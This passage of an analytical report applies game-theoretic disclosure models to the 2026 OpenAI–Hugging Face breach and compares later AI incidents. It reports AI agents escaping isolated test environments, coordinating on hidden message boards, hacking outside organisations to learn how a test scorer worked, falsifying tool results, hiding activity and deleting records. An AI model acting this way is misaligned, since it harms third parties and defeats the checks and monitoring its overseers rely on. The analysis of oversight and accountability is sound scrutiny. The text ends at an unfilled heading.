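The experts in that model disagree about a single quantity. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that when there are several quantities and more than one expert, full revelation is generally possible, however large the conflict of interest. An earlier version of the paper, Battaglini (1999), gives simple conditions for this: the experts report simultaneously, their losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred outcome, and those preferred outcomes differ from the audience's in independent directions.

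Suppose the public wants to score both the attacker's skill and the weakness of the victim's defences. The perpetrator wants to inflate both scores equally, while the victim wants to inflate the attacker's skill and understate its own weakness by the same amount. The perpetrator then has no reason to misstate the difference between the scores, and the victim has no reason to misstate their sum, because the changes each wants would leave that figure the same. If the perpetrator reports that skill exceeds weakness by 3 and the victim reports a sum of 11, the public can work out that skill is 7 and weakness is 4.

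The method fails if both parties want to inflate both scores in the same proportion, because both can then be trusted about the difference between the scores but not about their sum. It also needs separate reports, which a joint account doesn't provide. On shared questions, Hugging Face's own July 16 notice is therefore better evidence than Delangue's later statement in OpenAI's post.

### Side deals between a monitor and the party it watches

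So far the parties have acted separately. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when they can bargain privately. In its model, a supervisor observes an agent's work and has information that a principal wants. In one example, an engineer inspects a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the employer.

If the employer can see every payment, it can solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that he has no reason to lie, and penalising the worker for faults. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer reports fewer faults, the worker avoids the penalty, and they share the gain. In the extreme case, where the employer observes only delivery, the engineer's reports become useless at any wage. Tirole notes that this does not always happen. An employer who later sees some sign of the true quality can tie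 the engineer's pay to it.

He expected most hidden rewards to be favours instead of money, and argued that long relationships make them easier to enforce because each side can return a favour later. That could be why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations as evidence that such coalitions exist. Foremen there usually sided with their workers and gave their superiors little reliable information.

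In an AI incident, the public is the principal, the victim is the informed monitor, and the perpetrator is the party the victim has observed. The public is in a worse position than Tirole's employer because it does not pay the victim to report, while a perpetrator could offer the victim model access, computing power or future business. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its cyber models, but it announced this, and no evidence connects the access to any omission.

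### An invented example

The following numbers are invented and do not describe OpenAI or Hugging Face. After a break-in, three facts can become public: the AI was remarkably capable (C), the perpetrator ignored warnings (W), and the victim's defences were weak (D). Both the perpetrator and the victim know all three facts and can prove them.

Publicity about C has a payoff of +5 for the perpetrator, which sells the AI, and +1 for the victim, which looks less careless. Publicity about W shifts blame to the perpetrator, so the perpetrator gets −4 and the victim +3. Publicity about D shifts blame to the victim, so the perpetrator gets +2 and the victim −6. Both parties want C known, so it always comes out, and the four possible outcomes differ only in whether W and D come out too.

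| Facts the public learns | Perpetrator's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 5 | 1 |
| C and D | 7 | −5 |
| C and W | 1 | 4 |
| C, W and D | 3 | −2 |

Both companies do better if the public learns only C than if it learns everything. But if each has to decide once, without seeing the other's choice, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The perpetrator gains 2 by revealing D, whether or not the victim reveals W, and the victim gains 3 by revealing W, whatever the perpetrator does. Both therefore talk, and the public benefits by learning all three facts.

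To keep W and D hidden, the companies need a bargain or a continuing relationship. If future business together is worth more than 2 to the perpetrator and more than 3 to the victim, and either would lose it by talking, neither will talk. Fear of a reply can also keep them silent. A perpetrator that reveals D may hope to raise its payoff from 5 to 7, but if the victim responds by revealing W, the perpetrator ends up with 3. This requires no meeting or contract, but it would still be collusive disclosure if each company stayed silent on the understanding that the other would too.

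Sometimes one side would have to compensate the other for staying silent. Suppose that exposure of D harmed the victim by only 2. The victim would then prefer full airing, which would give it 2, to silence, which would give it 1. The perpetrator would still gain 2 from silence, so it could offer the victim a favour worth between 1 and 2, Tirole's hidden transfer, and leave both better off.

Suppose there is a fourth fact, that an ordinary precaution would have stopped the attack, and that its exposure would leave each company worse off by 2. Neither company gains by revealing it, whatever the other does, so it stays hidden without a bargain, a relationship or a threat. This is aligned disclosure without collusion. Someone who searched both companies' correspondence and found no evidence of an improper agreement would therefore still not know whether such a fact existed.

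### What makes silence risky

The bargain over W and D assumes that only the two companies can reveal anything. Suppose instead that W may leak, with probability p, and that a leak costs the perpetrator 10 in total. That includes the 4 that W would have cost anyway, plus 6 for having hidden it. Silence now gives the perpetrator 5 − 10p on average, and full airing still gives it 3. Silence is worthwhile only if

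5 − 10p > 3, or p < 0.2.

Several groups can raise p, even if each is unlikely to succeed alone. Journalists can compare statements and find people willing to talk. Employees know about internal warnings, and a company cannot easily monitor all of them or count on their loyalty after they leave. Other victims of the same AI system have their own records and gain nothing from the bargain. Suppose the independent chances of a leak are 5% through journalists, 10% through employees and 5% through other victims. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 19%, and silence is worth about 3.1 to the perpetrator, slightly more than honesty. Adding an investigator with a 10% chance of finding W would raise the total to about 27% and reduce the value of silence to 2.3.

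Deterrence depends on how likely the perpetrator thinks discovery is when it decides what to publish. An investigator appointed afterwards may find W but cannot have deterred anyone from hiding it unless companies expected the appointment. Publicity may also undermine the bargain, since the more the companies advertise C, the more reporters will look into the incident.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of a leak. If the perpetrator lost only 4 from a leak, the same as by confessing, silence would be the better choice at any leak probability below 0.5. If it lost 20 in total, silence would be better only below 0.1.

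The victim, by contrast, ends up with −2 if W leaks and the perpetrator retaliates by revealing D, the same as it would have received from full airing. It therefore risks nothing by joining the bargain unless D can also leak and having hidden it would add to the victim's loss. A rule that punishes only perpetrators for concealment could still break the bargain, which needs both parties, but it would give the victim no reason of its own to speak first.

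### What the models leave out

In his Nobel lecture, Milgrom (2024) defended unrealistic assumptions because they clear away the "dust and smoke" that hides how economic forces work. He added that people who apply the results must work hard to adapt them to the real world. For AI incidents, much of the difficulty in adapting them comes from reputation, law and people's honest motives.

Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to give the seller the strongest reason to mislead. AI companies deal with the same customers, officials and researchers repeatedly, and a company caught hiding one failure will find it harder to convince them about the next. But repeated dealings between the perpetrator and the victim also make a side deal easier to keep. A company may therefore have to weigh its reputation with the public against a valuable partnership, and the theory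 does not determine which will matter more.

A company may say nothing because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, because the police have asked it to wait, or because details of an unrepaired flaw would help other attackers. Readers who treated every silence as a confession would often be wrong. The law can require disclosure, and Kartik and colleagues compare such a duty to an infinite cost of concealment. The duty works only if someone can discover a breach.

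Finally, in the basic models, people care only about what the audience concludes. Many people dislike deceiving others, even when they would get away with it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* allows for this with a model in which lying is possible but carries a penalty, a middle case between talk that nobody can verify and evidence that nobody can fake. Kartik and colleagues likewise count the discomfort of hiding something as part of the penalty for concealment. Companies also consist of people who want different things. An engineer may publish an embarrassing detail because other defenders need it, and the invented payoffs leave out that motive.

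## How did the first joint account compare with the later record?

OpenAI published its July 21 post a day after it linked its models to the break-in, and it called the findings preliminary. It learned some of the facts that came out later only after publishing the post. Somebody in the company already knew other facts that the post left out, and OpenAI later reworded some facts that the post included. The omissions of known facts and the changes of wording may be evidence of selective framing, but the facts OpenAI discovered after July 21 are not.

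Most of the later record comes from the two companies. OpenAI extended its post on July 28 and 29, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 29. On August 5, OpenAI's researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) called what they presented "a more complete account". On August 26, OpenAI released its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

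Outsiders added two analyses. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the models' messages and reasoning, using access provided by OpenAI. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. In November, *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) summarised a critical report that the same group had published through Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP).

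In the table, the later facts come from OpenAI, except for the number of agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's share, and the main motive, which come from the METR and Redwood team.

| Subject | Joint account, July 21 | Later record | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | OpenAI found the activity "internally" | First alert in this response on July 19, after Hugging Face's notice | Date known, omitted |
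| Test environment | "Highly isolated" | Unintended internet access from May 26 | Known to an internal team, omitted |
| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | May 26, June 27 and July 5; tests resumed on July 7 | Known to staff, omitted |
| Contact between agents | Not mentioned | About 1,200 agents shared a message board | Board known, omitted; scale probably not yet known |
| Unreleased model | "Pre-release" | Research prototype never meant for release | Reworded |
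| GPT-5.6 Sol's share | Not given | About 5% of the activity | Probably not yet known |
| Motive | To steal test solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Probably not yet known |
| Other services | Not mentioned | Four accounts on four services | One known, omitted; no verdict on the rest |
| Damage at Hugging Face | Described in general terms | Code ran on 41 production machines | No verdict |
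| Shutdown of the models | No date | July 23 to July 29 | Mostly later events |

### Who noticed first

In the July post, OpenAI described how its models had entered Hugging Face's servers and then wrote that "OpenAI's security team discovered this anomalous activity internally." A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI had caught its models breaking into Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* repeated the claim and mentioned OpenAI's discovery before Hugging Face's.

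According to OpenAI's technical report, the alert on July 19 concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which had contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody connected the two until July 20, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The joint account did not mention that the victim had helped identify the perpetrator in this way.

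By then the break-in had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) had already cited a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed nothing until after the FBI had been told. OpenAI's staff knew the date of their own alert when they wrote the post, but they left it out. The omission was mild, because they began the post by saying that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the week before, so a careful reader could work out who had been first.

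### The warnings before the breach

The omission of earlier warnings is more serious. OpenAI's August report describes three.

On May 26, copies of a model running as agents reached the internet during training, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. An internal team noticed at about that time. It also saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were leaving each other notes. The board was in an internal service that supplied the agents with software.

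On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found the agents using the software service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Late on July 4, the agents crashed the service by overloading it. The next day, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Just after midnight GMT, agents reached the internet again by another route.

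Someone at OpenAI knew about each event when it happened, but it isn't clear how much the people who wrote the July post knew. OpenAI wrote in August that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response had been unaware of the message board and of how much the agents' communication mattered. That is plausible for early July, since a different team made the May sighting. It explains the July 21 post less well, because the security team knew about the board by then. Early on July 20, responders had disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages.

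The decision to resume testing on July 7 is easier to defend than the decision on June 27, when the staff knew that agents were moving through the network and let them continue. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem before the July tests, and the company had made repairs. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for the June decision. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for containing essentially no reasoning by OpenAI's employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff underestimated the danger, lacked the authority to stop the test, or felt they had to finish it.

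On September 29, the New York Times reported evidence of pressure from OpenAI's executives, in an article that the Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the break-in, two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives told them that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article's opening paragraphs, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

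Reporters saw the messages, so there is good evidence for the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two employees, who spoke anonymously. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* ("OpenAI reportedly received employee warnings before its AI got out of control, but executives ignored them"; 杨, 2026). He added that OpenAI knew it had to improve faster.

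The emails identify a weakness that OpenAI later admitted. It used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The emails don't show that anyone predicted an attack on another company, and neither of OpenAI's August documents mentions them.

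Those documents also describe some early signals differently. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary it published the same day that they "should have". The difference may be accidental, but OpenAI admits only in the summary that its response fell short.

More may come out, because people with inside knowledge of the investigation have left OpenAI. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported in October that three former employees had published a letter answering allegations about why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement. Nguyen and colleagues write that the three had raised alarms about the company's internal processes. The dispute does not show what the people who wrote the July post knew.

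### Was the environment "highly isolated"?

OpenAI's July description was defensible as an account of the design, and OpenAI disclosed in the same sentence that the models could reach a service for installing software. Three days later, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI contractor, pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that this connection meant the environment was not truly sealed.

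The phrase was misleading about how well the isolation had worked. Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the connecting service in June, and OpenAI staff had seen evidence of both before the break-in. Someone who read only the July post would have thought that the models had defeated a strong barrier for the first time. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the event looked like a big warning shot to outsiders but that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee also said that OpenAI did not monitor models under evaluation by default.

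### Which model did it, and why?

On July 21, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. "Pre-release" can mean unreleased, but many readers would have taken it to mean that a release was planned. The people who built the model knew what it was for, so OpenAI was rewording a fact it already knew.

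Each version suited OpenAI at the time. The first hinted that the company had something stronger on the way. By July 28, Altman was in Washington to argue for a quick release of OpenAI's latest model, which Axios described that day as the one that "just hacked into Hugging Face". With its July 28 statement, OpenAI could tell officials that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. However, according to the August report, agents running on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, regained administrator access to the software service on July 19. This does not contradict the earlier statement, which covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

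The July post also gave the impression that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, had done much of the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share at roughly 5%. The difference matters because OpenAI had cited the incident as evidence that the abilities of "models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol" carry over to the real world. Sol's agents did run code on a Hugging Face machine, which gives the claim some support, but the prototype, which no customer can use, did most of the hacking. OpenAI may not have known each model's share after one day.

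It is also unclear whether OpenAI exaggerated when it wrote that the attack showed "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Security researchers quoted in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) called the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Shea-Blymyer said "the front door was left open" on some of the accounts the models entered. But the August report lists several flaws that nobody knew about until the models found them, so both descriptions fit parts of the attack.

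The July account of the motive was wrong, or at least incomplete. OpenAI wrote that "all evidence" showed the models concentrating on finding a solution to ExploitGym, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers. Within hours of setting up a new message board on July 8, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret string for each task. They expected the automatic scorer to reject strings not obtained by the intended method, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

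The investigators reached this conclusion from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which OpenAI could hardly have analysed by July 21. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. These figures are estimates because the team had to leave much of the reading to AI tools it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI accepts the finding about the scorer in its August summary, but its technical report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

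The size of this collective counts somewhat against the theory that OpenAI exaggerated the incident for publicity. A story about a swarm of cooperating agents would have been more frightening than the one OpenAI told in July, and its staff already knew that agents were communicating. But mentioning the board would also have led reporters to ask when OpenAI first saw it.

### Who else was affected?

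The July 21 post named only one outside victim, Hugging Face. On July 28, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported another. The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests.

OpenAI presented these as discoveries from its continuing review, but it had known about one of them before July 21. The Hugging Face credentials its investigators found on July 20 came from an account the agents had been using for storage. The account belonged to a customer of a company OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Hugging Face told OpenAI that the same account had turned up in its own investigation.

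Both companies therefore knew about a third party's account, but neither the post nor Delangue's statement in it mentioned one. This looks like an omission that can happen without any agreement, because neither company gained by revealing it. They may also have had an innocent reason, such as wanting to warn the account's owner first, and OpenAI was still withholding the service's name in August. Hugging Face had also written on July 16 that the attacker was moving its control system between online services, so it had not completely hidden the involvement of outsiders.

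The damage at Hugging Face was greater than the first accounts suggested. The company had described a limited set of datasets and several credentials as affected. By August 26, the record included administrator-level access to a group of its servers, four private code repositories the agents had downloaded, and credentials for its internal messaging platform. OpenAI's report does not give the dates when Hugging Face learned of each, so it is unclear whether the company knowingly left any of them out in July.

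If Hugging Face held back details at first, it did not do so for long. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's July 29 timeline contained lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report, four weeks later, was almost all text. Hugging Face also recovered about 17,600 of the attack's actions, more than it had first reported. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that these took place over two and a half days, while Dubach reports about four and a half in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, presumably because they count from different starting points.

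### When did OpenAI stop the models?

The July 21 post listed five steps OpenAI was taking in response, which did not include shutting down the models. OpenAI had begun stopping the ExploitGym tests on July 19 and blocked new ones by July 20, but the prototype and closely related models were also running in other work. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used this family of models. But OpenAI also says it stopped training and running the prototype on July 25, and does not explain why the dates differ.

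On July 28, OpenAI told the public that it had "deactivated" the prototype. The next day, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. The public statement could still be literally true, since it referred to only one model. More likely, OpenAI mistakenly thought the shutdown was complete. The record contains no evidence that the leftover version did any harm.

### Who corrected the record?

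OpenAI published most of the corrections itself, which suggests it was not determined to protect the July story. It disclosed the other accounts within a week, described the message board to an audience of security experts, and reported the June 27 decision, which outsiders could not easily have discovered. It also gave the METR and Redwood team the transcripts that contradicted its first account of the motive.

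But outsiders were pressing OpenAI for more information, as Forlini (2026) reported on July 24 in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. The same day, Booth listed three basic facts the public lacked: how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together, and what instructions they had received. By the end of August, OpenAI had disclosed the first two. Its technical report still did not include the prompt, as Forlini pointed out, although one of the METR and Redwood team's seven questions was about the agents' instructions.

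Most of the facts that OpenAI knew and omitted in July reflected badly on OpenAI, and Hugging Face, which had never seen the June alert or the executives' emails, had no way of knowing them. Even if Hugging Face had been hostile, the first account would probably still have left them out. The third-party account is the only clear case of a fact that both companies knew and left out, and it proved to be minor.

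### Does "rogue" excuse the company?

Nguyen and colleagues object more to the wording than to the missing facts. In their view, calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" treats the model as if it had made the decisions. ("Misaligned" is the technical term for a model that pursues goals or uses methods its developers did not intend.) They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards" for which a company can be held accountable. They warn that investigators who start from the model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it".

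Their evidence is a list of human decisions over 64 days, from the first sighting on May 26 to the last shutdown on July 29. The list includes the decisions to let the test continue in June and to restart in July.

The June 27 entry in the authors' list is wrong. It gives figures of about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages, but those describe the second message board, which did not exist until July 8. The error makes the June decision look more reckless than the record shows. The other entries match OpenAI's own account and are enough to support the authors' main point.

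They go further and write that "there is no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". OpenAI's own tests partly support this claim. When it gave the models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI ran these tests after the event and adjusted its monitors to catch behaviour it already knew about, so the monitors may do less well against new behaviour.

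Others think the public needs to know about the models' behaviour itself. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI's staff, and none did. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified tool results, apparently to test a way of fooling the scorer. Some agents refused to take part. A list of management decisions would leave all of this out, and a company that repaired only its network would still have models that behave this way.

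Toner (2026), in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, calls it an open secret among developers that they had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists "still don't know how to prevent it". Researchers similarly argue in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents become more capable.

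These arguments are more compatible than they look. If developers expected this behaviour, OpenAI had more reason to monitor its tests, and the models' unpredictability is a poor excuse. Toner herself concludes that outsiders should oversee how companies use their most advanced models internally. OpenAI's own explanation also points to human choices. It found that cheating became more common because the training process sometimes rewarded it. "Misaligned" is a reasonable word for the result, provided readers remember that OpenAI trained the models.

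"Rogue" is worse because it suggests that the models broke the rules on their own, with no company responsible for them. Dubach avoids the problem by separating what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. OpenAI's August report is most evasive when it attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", although the company's staff had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in May.

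Nguyen and colleagues also make an argument that rests on the scope of the outside study, not on vocabulary. Under its agreement with OpenAI, the METR and Redwood team studied the models' behaviour but not the company's safeguards or internal investigation. OpenAI therefore gave the only detailed account of what its managers did.

### What the headlines repeated

Most news editors did not copy OpenAI's title about a partnership. Axios and PYMNTS both used "breach" in their first headlines, though both stories quoted the company's sentence about an "unprecedented" incident. Altman had described it more plainly on X as "a significant security incident", according to Common Dreams.

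Smaller outlets continued to describe the companies as partners. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident*, presented the perpetrator and the victim as fellow investigators. Bournemouth University's security team reprinted OpenAI's title and credited the disclosure to "a joint investigation", though the companies had worked separately until July 20. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation* wrongly reported that they had been "conducting joint evaluation work" when the breach occurred. Hugging Face had no part in the test. NeuronFeed is a poor source, and nobody can show that OpenAI's title caused the mistake, but a hurried reader of that title could easily make it.

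The word "rogue" spread much further, although OpenAI had not used it in the post. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* attributed the idea to the company. Reporters who used the word still examined OpenAI's managers. The New York Times used it in the first sentence of its report on the ignored emails.

Later headlines presented OpenAI as responsible for what it had known. Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) on August 26, and the Times' headline a month later was about employees whom OpenAI had ignored. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstated OpenAI's concession, which was only that the signals could have led to an earlier response. These few headlines are not a survey of the coverage, but editors seem to have shifted their focus to the company's conduct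 once OpenAI and its employees had given them the facts.

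## Are incidents disclosed differently when the victim gains nothing from publicity?

Hugging Face publicly thanked OpenAI and stood to gain from the publicity. One case is not enough to tell whether it thanked OpenAI because of that gain. But AI agents caused problems for many other organisations in 2026, and most had no AI models to promote. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the companies themselves have disclosed since July. If a shared incentive shaped the July account, victims without that incentive should have reacted differently, perhaps by speaking later, more coldly or in less detail.

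### A government that heard late

The closest comparison comes from Australia, where the perpetrator was again OpenAI but the victim had nothing to sell. Williams (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November at a senator's request. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

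OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. It wrote to Services Australia on September 10, at least 29 days later. The email went to an inbox where the public reports security flaws, and agency staff found it the next afternoon during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email, so the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay.

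In the email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and wrote that its model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions". OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model, but the wording sounds like a tip from a helpful researcher. Seven weeks earlier, it had publicly announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" at Hugging Face. The Medicare attack may have been simpler, and people write private emails differently from public announcements. Still, OpenAI used more dramatic language for the incident whose victim could also benefit from publicity.

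Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, Australian time, while attending the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He believed the agent had reached no personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He called the hack "unacceptable" and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Cyber Daily's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

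Australia's government had its own stake in the incident, however. Williams notes that the breach strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation the government wants to introduce in 2027. A government that plans to regulate AI companies benefits from reports that one behaved badly, so its interests were opposed to OpenAI's. It also wanted to control the timing of the announcement, because staff worried that OpenAI would go public before ministers were ready.

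### Websites whose owners had no say

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, is a clear example of an unconnected victim. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In Willison's timeline, AI agents began posting there on May 24, and a human moderator noticed on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. In the week from June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits. Because the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

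The public learned of this on September 4 from independent researchers, who had found the edits while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI denied a further allegation that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

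OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. The company said it had not disclosed the incident because the misalignment was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That reasoning considers only what the public would learn about the models, but the owner of a website full of machine-written notes has a different reason to want to know about it.

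OpenAI had also passed up an earlier opportunity to disclose the wiki incident. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to ask the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says it refused to answer, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. OpenAI did file a report on the incident with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

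Nolan quotes researchers and a watchdog group but nobody from the wiki. Reuters called the wiki a German website and other outlets followed, but it is based in Austria, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* ("How OpenAI's agents took over a Graz wiki"). Mistakes like this are more likely to go uncorrected when the victim has no press office.

Other researchers soon traced the agents to more than 20 further sites, including university link shorteners and RubyGems, a software package registry. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no total and that Reuters considered the behaviour "closer to spam" than to hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers thought these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed the former to use the web. That makes the case less serious than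 a break-in and could partly explain OpenAI's silence.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had the means to publicize what happened to it. On October 5 it reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* ("OpenAI agents in Wikipedia"), stresses that the foundation discovered this activity itself and that OpenAI had not reported it.

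### Anthropic's unnamed victims

Anthropic contacted its victims before publishing its findings. After reading OpenAI's July post, it began searching 141,006 of its own test runs on July 23. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It contacted all three organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

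Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One of these was a security company's scanner, and the model used its credentials to get further into the company's systems. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

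Anthropic named Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, and thanked it for its help. It did not name the victims, and it withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. The victims may have wanted this. The models had exploited weak passwords and an exposed debugging page, and one victim was a security company that had little to gain from telling customers its own scanner had run malware.

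Anthropic therefore had an interest in anonymity too, because an unnamed victim is unlikely to contradict it in public. A victim that gains nothing from publicity won't necessarily criticize the perpetrator, since the two may share an incentive to stay quiet, the reverse of the situation in July. There is no evidence that Anthropic and these companies agreed to hide anything beyond the companies' names.

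Anthropic later corrected its account, and the corrections made the company look worse. In July it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test setup more than the models. In September it withdrew this view and wrote that the models had acted recklessly and ignored evidence that their targets were real. It also reported that the model in the most damaging case had deleted records, which the company had not mentioned in July. Anthropic had drawn some optimism from the third model, which stopped when it realised its target was real, but conceded in September that this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran the episode.

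No victim publicly demanded these corrections. But the victims could have found the deletions in their own records, and Anthropic had agreed to show its transcripts to METR. While gathering those transcripts in August, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, and disclosed it on September 9.

Two other victims of Anthropic's models were public bodies, and their names became public. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

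The other was the Philadelphia Police Department, which received a false tip from a model in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The department criticized the company for taking about two months to notice and report it.

### OpenAI's own list

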